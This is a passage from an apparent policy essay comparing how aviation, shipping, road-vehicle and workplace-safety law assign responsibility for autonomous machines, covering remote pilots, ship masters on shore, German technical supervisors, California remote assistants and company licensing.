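A licence also helps its holder to refuse an unsafe order. Suppose a driverless bus has stopped, the passengers are complaining, and a manager tells the supervisor to restart it before she knows what went wrong. An ordinary employee who refused would be disobeying an instruction, but a licensed supervisor can reply that the decision is legally hers and that she could lose her livelihood over it. The manager also can't hand the job to an unlicensed colleague. In shipping, the main safety treaty, SOLAS, explicitly forbids a ship's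 owner or anyone else to stop the master from taking a decision that he or she judges necessary for safety.

Courts benefit as well, because a licensed job has a syllabus that shows a judge what its holder ought to know.

All this assumes that the licence holder has real power over the machine. The rules for aircraft, ships and road vehicles differ a good deal in how far they ensure that.

### The pilot in command

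Under American aviation law, the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft (14 CFR 91.3). In an emergency that calls for immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must explain the deviation in writing if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks.

In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of a US Airways jet over New York. A controller offered Captain Chesley Sullenberger runways at two airports, but the decision about where to land was Sullenberger's. He judged that he couldn't reach either airport and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.

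The pilot must also check that the aircraft is fit to fly. The FAA can suspend or revoke a pilot's certificate for careless flying that endangers people, even if nobody is hurt. All of this still applies when the autopilot is on. If an employer tells a pilot to take off with ice on the wings, she would be breaking the rules herself by obeying, so she has a good reason to refuse.

A licensed pilot has final authority in the air but shares responsibility for the flight. Under the FAA's rules for scheduled airlines, the pilot and a licensed dispatcher on the ground are jointly responsible for planning and releasing a flight, and the airline is responsible for operational control. After a crash, American courts can also hold the airline, the manufacturer or the government's air traffic controllers liable.

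### From the cockpit to the drone

The FAA first had to establish that a drone was an aircraft. It tried to fine Raphael Pirker $10,000 for flying a small foam aeroplane recklessly around the University of Virginia in 2011. An administrative judge dismissed the case in March 2014 because he thought the rule didn't cover model aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals in such cases, reversed his decision that November, and Pirker settled for $1,100 without admitting fault.

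Part 107, the FAA's rules for drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kg), took effect in August 2016. It requires every flight to have a "remote pilot in command" who, in wording borrowed from section 91.3, is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it. The remote pilot must also make sure that the drone will pose no undue hazard if it goes out of control for any reason, and must be able to direct it so that it keeps to the rules. A drone may therefore follow a programmed route only if the remote pilot can change it. A person without a certificate may handle the controls only if the remote pilot is supervising directly and can take over at once.

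The certificate is fairly easy to get. Applicants must be at least 16, pass a security check and score 70 percent on a 60-question multiple-choice test about subjects such as airspace, weather and emergency procedures. There is no flying test. Every 24 months, holders must complete recurrent training, which the FAA offers free online. A remote pilot may be in charge of only one drone at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver, as it has for light shows in which one person directs hundreds of drones.

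Part 107 gives a drone pilot the same responsibility as an airline captain but requires far less proof of skill. That is defensible for a small drone that its pilot can see. In 2025, the FAA proposed separate rules, known as Part 108, for larger drones flying out of sight. These rules would shift most of the responsibility to the operating company.

The European Union's drone regulation, 2019/947, also relies on a remote pilot, defined to include someone who monitors an automatic flight and can change its course at any time. For most low-risk flights, the pilot must take an online course, score at least 75 percent on a 40-question exam, and renew the certificate after five years. Riskier flights usually need an authorisation, which goes to the operating company and specifies what its pilots must be able to do.

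The regulation treats a flight as autonomous if the remote pilot can't intervene. The operating company doesn't have to name a remote pilot for such a flight, but must instead allocate the pilot's tasks under its own procedures. This is sensible, since a licence is no use to someone who can't act. But it also limits the view that a licensed individual should answer, because that person has less to answer for as the machine does more by itself.

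### A ship's master on shore

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, keeps an individual in charge of a ship even when no one is aboard. Its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which a committee of member states adopted in May 2026, took effect for cargo ships on 1 July. The code isn't binding, and states can try it out while the IMO prepares a mandatory version. The IMO expects to adopt that version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026). Several delegations thought this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead, according to the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*.

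Under the code, every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times and has the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre on land, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns on one voyage, as long as only one is responsible at a time.

Suppose a cargo ship leaves Rotterdam with two technicians on board who are repairing a pump. The master has to sail with them. Once a boat has taken all three off, a second master at a centre on shore takes command, but only after she has had enough time to understand the ship's situation and is fully familiar with the ship and the centre. From then on she receives the ship's alerts. If the navigation software proposes a detour round bad weather, she should have to check and approve the new voyage plan before the software can use it. If the ship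 can no longer operate within its limits, perhaps because the radio link has failed, it should enter a "fallback state" that its designers have planned and tested. The company's safety management system, its documented process for finding, reducing and reviewing risks, should preserve the master's "overriding authority" throughout.

Under the code, the ship and the remote operations centre each need a safety certificate. The people in the centre should meet at least the standards of STCW, the 1978 treaty on the training and certification of seafarers. On a natural reading, a master on shore therefore needs the same certificate as a master at sea. The code also calls for extra training in remote operation and familiarisation with the particular ship. The IMO hasn't yet created a certificate for remote command. It plans to write guidance while states gain experience with the code, and to set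 mandatory training standards later.

Much is still unsettled. Another passage says only that national authorities "may" consider the STCW standards for jobs in a remote operations centre. They may also treat the centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge, so that watchkeeping rules apply there. IMO reports that one delegation thought nobody had enough experience of these centres to decide that. The code allows each ship only one master at a time, but it doesn't limit how many ships a master may have. gCaptain, a shipping news site, lists the master's legal role, remote operators' responsibilities and liability among the issues that an earlier IMO review left unresolved. The code now settles the master's role, but as a safety code it doesn't determine who compensates the victims of a collision.

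### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has some of the most detailed rules for people who supervise driverless road vehicles. Under a 2021 act, each vehicle must have a technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*), a person who can switch off the autonomous driving function and approve manoeuvres. She doesn't steer and needn't watch the road continuously. When the vehicle proposes a manoeuvre that requires her approval, such as crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry, she must assess it and approve it if the data let her judge that it is safe. She must also switch the function off when the vehicle signals the need, and contact the passengers as soon as it enters a minimal risk condition. The work resembles a remote assistant's, but she can also shut the vehicle down.

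Her qualifications are set out in section 14 of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a regulation from the federal transport ministry that Germans shorten to AFGBV. A technical supervisor must:

- have a degree or a state-certified technician's diploma in mechanical, automotive, electrical, aerospace or aircraft engineering
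- have completed the manufacturer's training for the vehicle
- hold a valid driving licence for that class of vehicle
- be reliable, which the authorities judge from a certificate of good conduct and official driver records.

More than three penalty points rule a candidate out. An ordinary German driver loses the licence only at eight.

With the consent of the vehicle's keeper, usually the operating company, the technical supervisor may use assistants. They don't need a degree, but they must have at least three years' professional experience in transport or with motor vehicles. At least once a year, the manufacturer must train them to handle the vehicle and tell them about significant changes to it. The training ends with a practical test in which they deal with simulated faults. Section 14 doesn't require a yearly test for the technical supervisor, so her knowledge of the vehicle could be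 more out of date than her assistants'.

The rule most relevant to the warehouse case is about restarting. Before ending a vehicle's minimal risk condition, the technical supervisor must investigate what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and must document her findings. If a defect caused the stop, she must take over the driving manually until someone has permanently fixed it. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, it must leave the road immediately, and she investigates afterwards using the stored driving data.

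A German supervisor who released a vehicle for the twelfth time without looking would be breaking a specific rule, so the injured person's lawyer wouldn't need a general argument about what a careful person would have done. The records of the previous eleven stops would also show who knew about the faulty sensor, and since when.

However, Section 14 doesn't give the technical supervisor a licence of her own, as a pilot has. The authorities examine her papers when the keeper applies for permission to run vehicles in a particular area, and they must withdraw the keeper's permit if it no longer has qualified staff. The keeper must also provide the rooms and computer systems she needs. If she has a near miss, the authorities have no supervisor's licence to suspend, although she could lose her driving licence for other reasons, and her job with it.

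The technical supervisor also carries less liability than her title might suggest. German law makes the vehicle's keeper liable without fault for injuries the vehicle causes, and requires the keeper to insure the supervisor as well. A victim who sues her personally must prove that she was at fault. Germany has therefore adopted the part of this view that concerns competence, but leaves most of the cost of accidents with the keeper.

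The German parliament last amended the regulation through a law of 12 May 2026, and section 14 still contains all these requirements. More changes may follow. *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2026), an entry in the parliament's lobbying register by the self-driving company MOTOR Ai, mentions a revision of both the act and the regulation, but it dates from April and may refer to the May law.

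### Germany's remote drivers

Since 1 December 2025, a separate German regulation has allowed people to steer vehicles on public roads from a control centre. According to Bird & Bird's *Germany*, a law firm's summary of the rules, remote drivers must be at least 21, have held a licence for the vehicle class for three years, have no more than three penalty points, complete special training and meet the fitness standards for carrying passengers. They must also be employed by the vehicle's keeper, but they don't need a degree. Their vehicles may travel at up to 80 km/h within approved areas, and the scheme is a five-year trial.

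The different entry requirements make sense, because a technical supervisor mostly diagnoses problems and a remote driver drives. The difference in liability is larger. A remote driver counts as the vehicle's driver, and under German law a driver must compensate an injured person unless the driver can show that the accident wasn't his or her fault. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's draft *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (November 2024) applied this status to anyone who is steering or is "required to" steer, which would include a remote driver who looks away from the screen.

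Holding the licensed individual responsible could be harsh when the equipment is to blame. The draft defined a "travel delay", the distance that a vehicle covers without control while data cross the network. At 80 km/h a vehicle moves about 22 metres a second, so with a lag of a fifth of a second it travels more than four metres before the remote driver's braking has any effect. Licensing the driver does not shorten that distance. After a collision, the remote driver would need the keeper's data to show that the lag caused it and that she reacted in time.

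The employment rule ensures that the company responsible for the vehicle is also responsible for training the driver. But Bird & Bird points out that it rules out some services, such as an outside firm that would drive a private owner's car home. It also makes remote drivers rely on wages from the company whose unsafe orders they are supposed to refuse. Airline pilots have the same problem, but their certificates are valid with any airline that will hire them, while a driver trained on one company's control system may find it harder to leave.

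### Duties that need someone on the spot

Many of a driver's legal duties were written for someone beside the vehicle. German drivers must put out a warning triangle after a breakdown, secure their load and wait at the scene of an accident. Bird & Bird notes that the remote driving rules treat the person in the control centre as the driver without adapting these duties. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, finds the same problem with fully driverless vehicles and adds duties concerning child seats and first aid.

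Read literally, these rules would put a remote driver in breach at almost every breakdown. A court is unlikely to punish someone for failing to do the impossible, but it would still have to decide who should have sent a person with a warning triangle. The problem is more serious at sea, where a master must go and help people in distress. An uncrewed ship can relay a distress call and may be able to stand by, but it has nobody on board to pull people out of the water.

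Under the IMO code, remote operators shouldn't receive any task they can't carry out safely and effectively from shore. This is fair to the individual, and other regulators could copy it. But someone still has to put out a warning triangle when a driverless vehicle breaks down, and only the operating company can hire the roadside crew to do it. A licensed person can answer for calling that crew promptly, but not for the company's failure to hire one.

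### Licences that certify the old job

An STCW certificate shows that its holder can run a ship from the bridge, and a technical supervisor's bus licence shows that she can drive a bus, though she may rarely do so. Such training still has some value, because someone who has brought a ship through fog knows what to worry about when the radar picture looks wrong. But supervising from a distance involves other skills, such as taking over a situation halfway through and noticing that data have stopped arriving.

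Ocean Infinity, which runs uncrewed vessels, makes a similar point in MarineLink's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*. It argues that experience at sea still matters, but that people increasingly apply it by supervising several vessels from shore, with different shift patterns and handovers. The company has a commercial interest in presenting remote work favourably, but the job it describes differs enough from a conventional ship master's that a conventional certificate can only be part of the proof of competence.

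The IMO code could make the mismatch worse because it lets national authorities accept remote experience as equivalent to time at sea when people in remote operations centres renew their certificates. This spares them from going back to sea every few years to stay certified. But after a decade of working only remotely, a master could still be certified to command a crewed ship in a storm. A separate certificate for remote command would avoid this, and the IMO's planned training standards would be a suitable place to introduce it.

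Bitkom makes almost the opposite complaint about Germany. It accepts training on the specific vehicle but considers the required engineering degree irrelevant. It argues that a general degree doesn't show that someone can work safely with a particular driving system, and that the requirement excludes capable people without making the roads measurably safer. Bitkom also says that Germany is struggling to move from trials to regular service while other countries expand faster. It has an obvious interest in cheaper staff and offers no accident data for its safety claim. But the ministry's degree requirement is hard to defend on the tasks alone, since judging whether a bus can safely pass a parked lorry takes no knowledge of engineering, though working out why its sensors failed may well require some.

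Section 14 already allows for some of this. Only the technical supervisor needs the degree, and assistants with experience and a driving licence can release manoeuvres. The regulation doesn't fix how many assistants she may have, so a company could run a large control room with few engineers. The barrier is lower than Bitkom's criticism implies, though the supervisor's responsibility becomes less meaningful if she sees only a fraction of her assistants' decisions.

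Bitkom's larger proposal is to let a company serve as technical supervisor, with employees carrying out the duties on its behalf. Bitkom would make the fleet's operating company the main party responsible for daily operation, because that company controls where the vehicles run, who monitors them and how well they are maintained. That control is a good reason to make the company pay for accidents. It is a less convincing reason to do without a named person, since an employee who acts only on the company's behalf has no authority of her own to refuse a manager's order. The law could let the company hold the post and still give one qualified employee on each shift the right to keep a vehicle stopped.

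## The view that the operating company should answer

In the warehouse case, the operating company chose the robots, set the staffing and kept a faulty sensor in service. On this view, the company should answer first for the worker's broken leg, because it controls most of the risk and can afford to pay.

The economic argument comes from *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), in which the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should usually place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. On the warehouse figures, each unchecked alarm adds $18 to the expected cost of injuries. If there are 60 alarms a night and one supervisor can properly check only 40, the other 20 add $360. A second supervisor at $30 an hour costs $240 for an eight-hour shift, so a company that has to pay for injuries saves money by hiring one. If the first supervisor has to pay instead,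 the company saves money by not hiring a second, and she has no power to hire one herself.

If half of the injured never claim, or can't prove what went wrong, the company's expected cost falls to $180 and the second supervisor no longer looks worth her wages. So a right to sue isn't enough by itself. Regulators also have to make companies carry insurance, keep records and accept inspections.

Ability to pay matters too. At $30 an hour, the supervisor earns about $62,000 a year, so a $200,000 injury would cost her more than three years' pay. *Express Terms* (2026), a regulatory text from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, requires any company that tests driverless vehicles on public roads to show that it could pay $5 million in damages.

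Blaming the person nearest the accident can also hide a decision that managers made earlier. The British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. But managers had turned down requests from the fleet's captains for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. The official inquiry found fault at every level of the company. A manslaughter prosecution of the company collapsed in 1990 because English law then required proof that a senior individual was personally guilty. Parliament removed that requirement in 2007, and a company can now commit the offence through the way its senior managers organise its work.

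Some failures are no individual's fault. On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped all over the city. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. A remote assistant on duty that evening could have made no mistakes and still left most of the cars stranded, because she had not decided how many colleagues would be working.

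### Drones without a licensed pilot

The FAA has proposed drone rules based on company responsibility. Under the existing Part 107, a certified remote pilot normally has to keep the drone in sight. The proposed Part 108, set out in the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), would allow routine flights out of the pilot's sight for purposes such as parcel delivery, farming and aerial surveys. *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025) lists the proposed limits as 400 feet above the ground and 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) including the load.

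No one involved would need a pilot certificate. Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* describes a shift from certifying individuals to making the company responsible for having qualified staff on every mission. The company would have to fill two posts:

- The operations supervisor resembles a chief of operations. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, by a drone-training company, quotes the FAA as making this person "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safety and security of all the company's drones. The words come almost unchanged from the rule for airline captains.
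- The flight coordinator has "tactical oversight" of drones in the air. AIN's *Drone Industry Faces Talent Crunch* (2026) explains that automation would handle routine flying while the coordinator monitors it, gives high-level commands and intervenes when necessary.

Suppose a company delivers parcels with 80 drones from a depot outside Dallas. On a windy afternoon, the coordinator notices three drones struggling to stay on course and orders them back. The operations supervisor decides whether to ground the other 77. If she keeps them flying and one falls on a cyclist, the FAA can't suspend her pilot certificate, because she doesn't need one. The agency would have to act against the company's permission to fly.

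That permission would have two tiers. An operating permit would cover smaller or less risky fleets, with up to 100 active drones for parcel delivery and 25 for most other commercial work. A company would need an operating certificate to fly more drones or to fly over more crowded places. Before issuing a certificate, the FAA would examine the company more closely and expect a formal training programme and a safety management system.

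At the Dallas depot, such a system might begin with a record of every drone that the wind pushed off course. The company would use those records to set a wind limit, teach it to the coordinators and then check whether they stopped flying when the wind exceeded it. If they didn't, managers would have to find out why. The warehouse had no such system, and nobody was given the job of dealing with the eleven stops in one aisle. But with 80 drones, the Dallas company could operate under a permit, which wouldn't require it to set up such a system.

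Dropping the pilot certificate loses less than it may seem to, because Part 107's 60-question test barely measures whether someone can manage 80 drones in a gale, and a company's own training could be much more relevant. The bigger loss is independent checking, since the FAA would not itself test the coordinator. She would also have no personal qualification to take to another employer if she fell out with this one. AIN reports that a company managing a handful of simultaneous flights today could have 100 or 200 under the new rules, so a badly trained coordinator could do far more damage than a bad Part 107 pilot.

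One part of the proposal would move responsibility from the drone company to the pilots of crewed aircraft. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to these drones in some circumstances, though not near airports or over the most crowded areas. The pilot of an old crop duster would then have a duty to avoid a small drone that is very hard to see. The drone company would be better placed to prevent the collision because it chooses the route and the sensors. The FAA reopened public comments on this point in January 2026, and a later GAO report found gaps in the FAA's planning for keeping drones and crewed aircraft apart.

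As of 3 December 2026, the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July. Congress had set a deadline of 7 December. Major changes look unlikely. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* quotes Pete Meachum, the transport department's chief of staff, as saying that what is already public "is very much what's coming".

### Britain's user in charge and licensed company

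Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is the "user in charge" when a car that the government has authorised as self-driving is driving itself. She generally can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives, so she commits no offence if it runs a red light.

The car may issue a "transition demand", a request to take over within a set time. Once that time runs out, she loses her immunity and is responsible for the driving again, whether or not she has touched the wheel, so she must stay fit to drive. Her immunity also doesn't cover matters unrelated to the driving, such as insurance and where she leaves the car parked.

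The company that obtained the authorisation, called the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for how the car drives. It will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer.

Some vehicles, such as driverless taxis, will have no user in charge. Their passengers have no driving duties, so a company with an operator's licence must oversee the journey, with general responsibility for detecting problems and responding to them. Using such a vehicle on the road without a driver or licensed oversight is a crime. If a taxi stops on a level crossing, the licensed company must notice the problem and deal with it, while the authorised entity may have to explain why the taxi stopped there. One firm can hold both roles.

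Regulators can fine these companies, order them to fix a problem or make amends, and suspend or withdraw their permission. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The government can require the company to nominate an individual responsible for that information, and prosecutors can charge that person as well.

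Under an earlier act, from 2018, if a vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to work out which company was at fault.

The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, took a similar approach to vehicles driven from a control room. In 2023 it recommended that remote drivers shouldn't be prosecuted for faults beyond their control, such as a failed connection, and that the company should answer for those. This would protect remote drivers more than Germany's rule, which presumes that they were at fault.

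The Act leaves most of the licensed company's duties to later regulations. These must set how quickly the company has to respond to a stranded vehicle, how it should train its staff and what it must report. The government also has to set out safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June 2025, it said that pilot services could begin in spring 2026 and that it would put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. Until the licensing regulations exist, nobody can say how much Britain will require of these companies.

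### California's rules for people at a distance

California already has detailed rules for such staff. On 28 April 2026, its DMV adopted regulations that the agency's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls the most comprehensive of their kind in the nation. They place most duties on the "manufacturer", the company that makes the automated driving technology or fits it to vehicles. In a service like Waymo's, that company also runs the fleet.

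The rules on testing distinguish remote drivers, who do some or all of the driving in real time, from remote assistants, who may only advise a vehicle or tell it to stop safely.

A remote driver needs an individual state permit and a licence for that type of vehicle, held for at least three years. Candidates can't have more than one violation point, an at-fault crash that hurt someone, or a conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years. A remote assistant needs only a valid driving licence and training. The company must train and certify both drivers and assistants for each type of task or request, so an assistant certified to help with a blocked lane might not be certified to deal with a crash. Both must also be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop.

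An earlier draft required permits for remote assistants too. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department dropped the requirement after objections that assistants don't drive and that the permit existed mainly to let it check driving records. It added that permits would burden companies because these workers "may frequently enter or leave a manufacturer's employment". The point about driving is reasonable, but high turnover could equally support a permit, because new recruits have little experience and the company has an incentive to put them to work quickly.

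Companies must describe how they decide the number of assistants on duty, but the testing rules don't set a minimum. According to the Assembly briefing, remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour window, but the rules set no such limit for remote drivers of lighter vehicles. Drivers of ordinary taxis in California have to take a break after 12 hours.

The DMV's new sanctions are more practical than its old ones. Before April, it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, and according to the briefing, it had acted against only two companies. One was Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. In August 2023, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. That October, another driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which stopped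 and then dragged her for 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash. Cruise never got its driverless permit back, and General Motors later closed the service.

The DMV can now impose a penalty smaller than a ban without the company's agreement. It can reduce the fleet, restrict where and when the vehicles run, or require a person on board. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data showing it has fixed the problem. These powers should be easier to use than a ban, and a smaller fleet costs the company money every day.

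Traffic violations are harder to punish. When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, police can issue a notice of noncompliance, but they leave it in the car, and the company has to pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent. The police don't have to send the DMV their own copy. There is no set penalty, so a company could collect many notices without any certain consequence, whereas a human driver would face a fine and might eventually lose her licence.

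The rules on emergency calls may matter more after the San Francisco blackout. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer an emergency official's call within 30 seconds, with someone who understands the vehicle's situation. They must also order their vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official request. A remote assistant can't meet these deadlines alone if the company hasn't hired enough people.

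### What seven companies told Senator Markey

A regulator needs to know how often a company's vehicles need human help to judge whether the company has enough staff. In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, put 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, and his office followed up on their replies. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report, states that all seven refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles.

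Their refusal doesn't show that the vehicles need help often. Even a high figure wouldn't necessarily indicate danger, since a car programmed to be cautious may request confirmation it doesn't need. But without the figure, outsiders can't repeat the warehouse calculation to see whether another assistant would be worth the cost. The companies have the figure, and a claimant's lawyer would usually have to sue to get it.

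Tesla's silence matters most because the company told the senator that its remote staff can take control of a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Under California's definitions, an employee who did that would be a remote driver.

The inquiry also found that about half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, had told a Senate hearing that some were in the Philippines, but couldn't say how many. Waymo requires its overseas assistants to hold a local driving licence, but not an American one. None of the other six companies uses overseas assistants. Of those six, only Motional has assistants without an American licence, and they are a few people who can't get one because of a disability. Markey's office argues that road rules vary between countries and that people who influence a car's behaviour on American roads should have passed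 an American test.

Waymo replied that its assistants aren't drivers. A spokesperson said that they generally answer multiple-choice questions from the vehicle, and that staff in both countries are trained for the regions they support (Blaze Media, *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its driverless taxis*, 2026). Peña testified that the car "is always in charge" of driving and treats an assistant's answer as one additional input.

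California has effectively sided with Waymo, since the DMV told the Assembly committee that a foreign licence counts as valid. The senator's argument still has some merit, because an assistant in Manila who has never driven in California could misread a local sign. But his report doesn't compare the mistakes of assistants with and without American licences, and a licence test may be a poor measure of how well someone judges a scene through a car's cameras. Waymo could resolve much of this dispute by publishing its assistants' error rates.

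Distance also adds delay. The table shows the one-way data delays the companies reported between vehicle and assistant, and how far a car would travel in that time at 30 miles per hour.

| Company | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, average | 100–140 | 1.3–1.9 m |
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 | 2.0 m |
| Nuro | 200 | 2.7 m |
| Waymo, assistants overseas | 250 | 3.4 m |
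| Motional, vehicle to assistant | 300 | 4.0 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 | 4.5 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 | 6.7 m |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but says no study or federal standard gives a limit for remote assistance. A remote assistant needs several seconds to look at the scene and choose an answer, so another tenth of a second hardly matters if the car is waiting at the kerb, but it could matter if the car keeps moving while it waits for the answer and a child steps out after the camera image was sent.

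All seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on an assistant's wrong information. If a car can't reliably reject bad advice, how the company chooses and trains its assistants matters more, which strengthens the case for making the company disclose both.

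### Who inside the company can say no

The main objection to company responsibility is that only a person can refuse an order. In the depot outside Dallas, the coordinator may think the wind is too strong and want to ground all 80 drones, while the operations supervisor has hundreds of parcels to deliver and tells her to keep flying. Unlike a pilot, the coordinator has neither final authority nor a certificate to lose. In many American states, she could sue if the company fired her for refusing to break the law, but her case would be weaker if the legal duty belonged to the company and she merely thought the order unwise.

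Supporters can reply that a company that pays for accidents has good reason to listen to her, and over several years that is probably true. But the supervisor gains from tonight's deliveries, and most flights in a strong wind end without injury. She may have changed jobs by the time an accident happens, and the company's insurer pays for it.

Airlines and shipping companies have tried to solve this by making named people responsible for safety. US airlines must have an accountable executive who controls money and staff and has ultimate responsibility for safety. They must also give employees a confidential way to report hazards. International shipping rules, written after the *Herald* and other disasters, require a designated person on shore with direct access to the highest level of management. These arrangements work best on problems that develop slowly. A warehouse supervisor could have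 used one to report the faulty sensor after the third false alarm, but they are less useful to a coordinator who has ten minutes before the wind gets worse.

The new rules for autonomous machines only partly fill that gap. Part 108 would give final authority to the operations supervisor, who is also the person most likely to be under pressure to deliver. The individual a British company nominates is responsible for information, not for day-to-day operating decisions. California makes sure that an assistant can stop a car, but that does not protect her job if she does.

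*DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a revised bill in Washington, DC, dated 9 November, that would let the city limit the hours of remote staff, set ratios of remote staff to vehicles and require the staff to hold a driving licence. The bill would also cap each company's fleet at 200 vehicles. A rested remote assistant with fewer cars to watch is more likely to notice a problem, but an ordinary driving licence wouldn't give her any authority over her manager.

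The objection calls for adding a safeguard while keeping the company responsible. The law could let the coordinator ground any drone she considers unsafe, and forbid the company to punish her for doing so in good faith. The operations supervisor could overrule her only by recording a reason that the FAA could later read. The company would still pay for accidents, and the record would help an injured cyclist prove what its managers knew.

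A right to stop works better for a delivery drone than for a driverless taxi. The drone endangers nobody if it stays at the depot, but a taxi that stops in a traffic lane can hold up a fire engine, as San Francisco's dispatchers found. The taxi's remote assistant therefore also needs a way to get it moved, and only the company can provide the staff and vehicles for that.

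## The view that the employer should answer in factories, warehouses and mines

In a factory, warehouse or mine, the people a robot is most likely to injure usually work for the company that runs it. That company owes them a duty as their employer, as well as any duty it owes for running the machines. On the industrial view, the employer should answer first, and should rely on a watchful person only where it can't make the work safe another way.

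### The order of controls

Safety engineers rank precautions by how little they depend on anyone's attention. The usual order is to remove the hazard, replace it with a lesser one, fit guards or automatic stops, write rules and train people, and finally hand out protective equipment such as helmets. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to follow a shorter version. They must design hazards out if they can, then protect people from those that remain, and only then warn users about what is left and tell them what training they need.

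A warehouse could remove the hazard by running its robots only when nobody is on the floor. If people and robots must work at the same time, it could separate them with barriers or fit sensors that stop a robot when someone is near. A supervisor at a screen ranks fourth, along with rules and training.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose people start to walk into a robot's path 100 times a year. A barrier turns back 95% of them, a sensor stops the robot for 99% of the rest, and a supervisor catches 80% of the cases the sensor misses. The expected number of collisions is 100 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.01 a year, or one every 100 years. Without the supervisor it would be one every 20 years, and without the sensor one every year. Multiplying the figures assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which is doubtful because a supervisor who trusts the sensor may stop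 checking.

An employer that relies on a supervisor's vigilance where a barrier would have worked is therefore at fault before she misses anything.

### The employer's duty and the competent person

American law obliges employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The federal workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, has no separate rules for robots, so its inspectors rely on this general duty and on older rules about guarding and servicing machines. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work requires workers to take care of themselves and others, but their obligations don't reduce the employer's responsibility.

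Britain's 1974 Act requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". English courts take this to mean that an employer must adopt a precaution unless its burden is grossly out of proportion to the risk, which is stricter than Hand's formula. Having other work to do might excuse the warehouse supervisor for not checking the camera, but it probably wouldn't excuse a British employer, which would have to fix the sensor, hire someone else or find another way to reduce the risk.

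Safety rules also restrict whom an employer may put in charge. OSHA's construction rules define a "competent person" as someone who can identify hazards and has the authority to correct them promptly. A well-trained supervisor who knows a sensor is faulty but lacks the authority to take the robot out of service would not meet that definition.

### Lockout and the authority to restart

The strictest rules apply when someone has to reach into a machine. OSHA's lockout rule, which dates from 1989, reserves this work for an "authorized employee", a worker whom the employer has trained to isolate the machine. She has to:

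1. tell everyone whose work depends on the machine
2. shut it down and disconnect it from every source of energy
3. fix her own padlock to the switch
4. release any stored energy, for instance by lowering a raised arm
5. try to start the machine, to check that it really is dead.

Each person who goes in fits their own padlock, and normally only that person may remove it, so nobody in a control room can restart the robot while a colleague is inside. The rule has an exception for minor, routine tasks during production if the employer provides other effective protection, and clearing a jam that happens ten times a night can easily seem like such a task.

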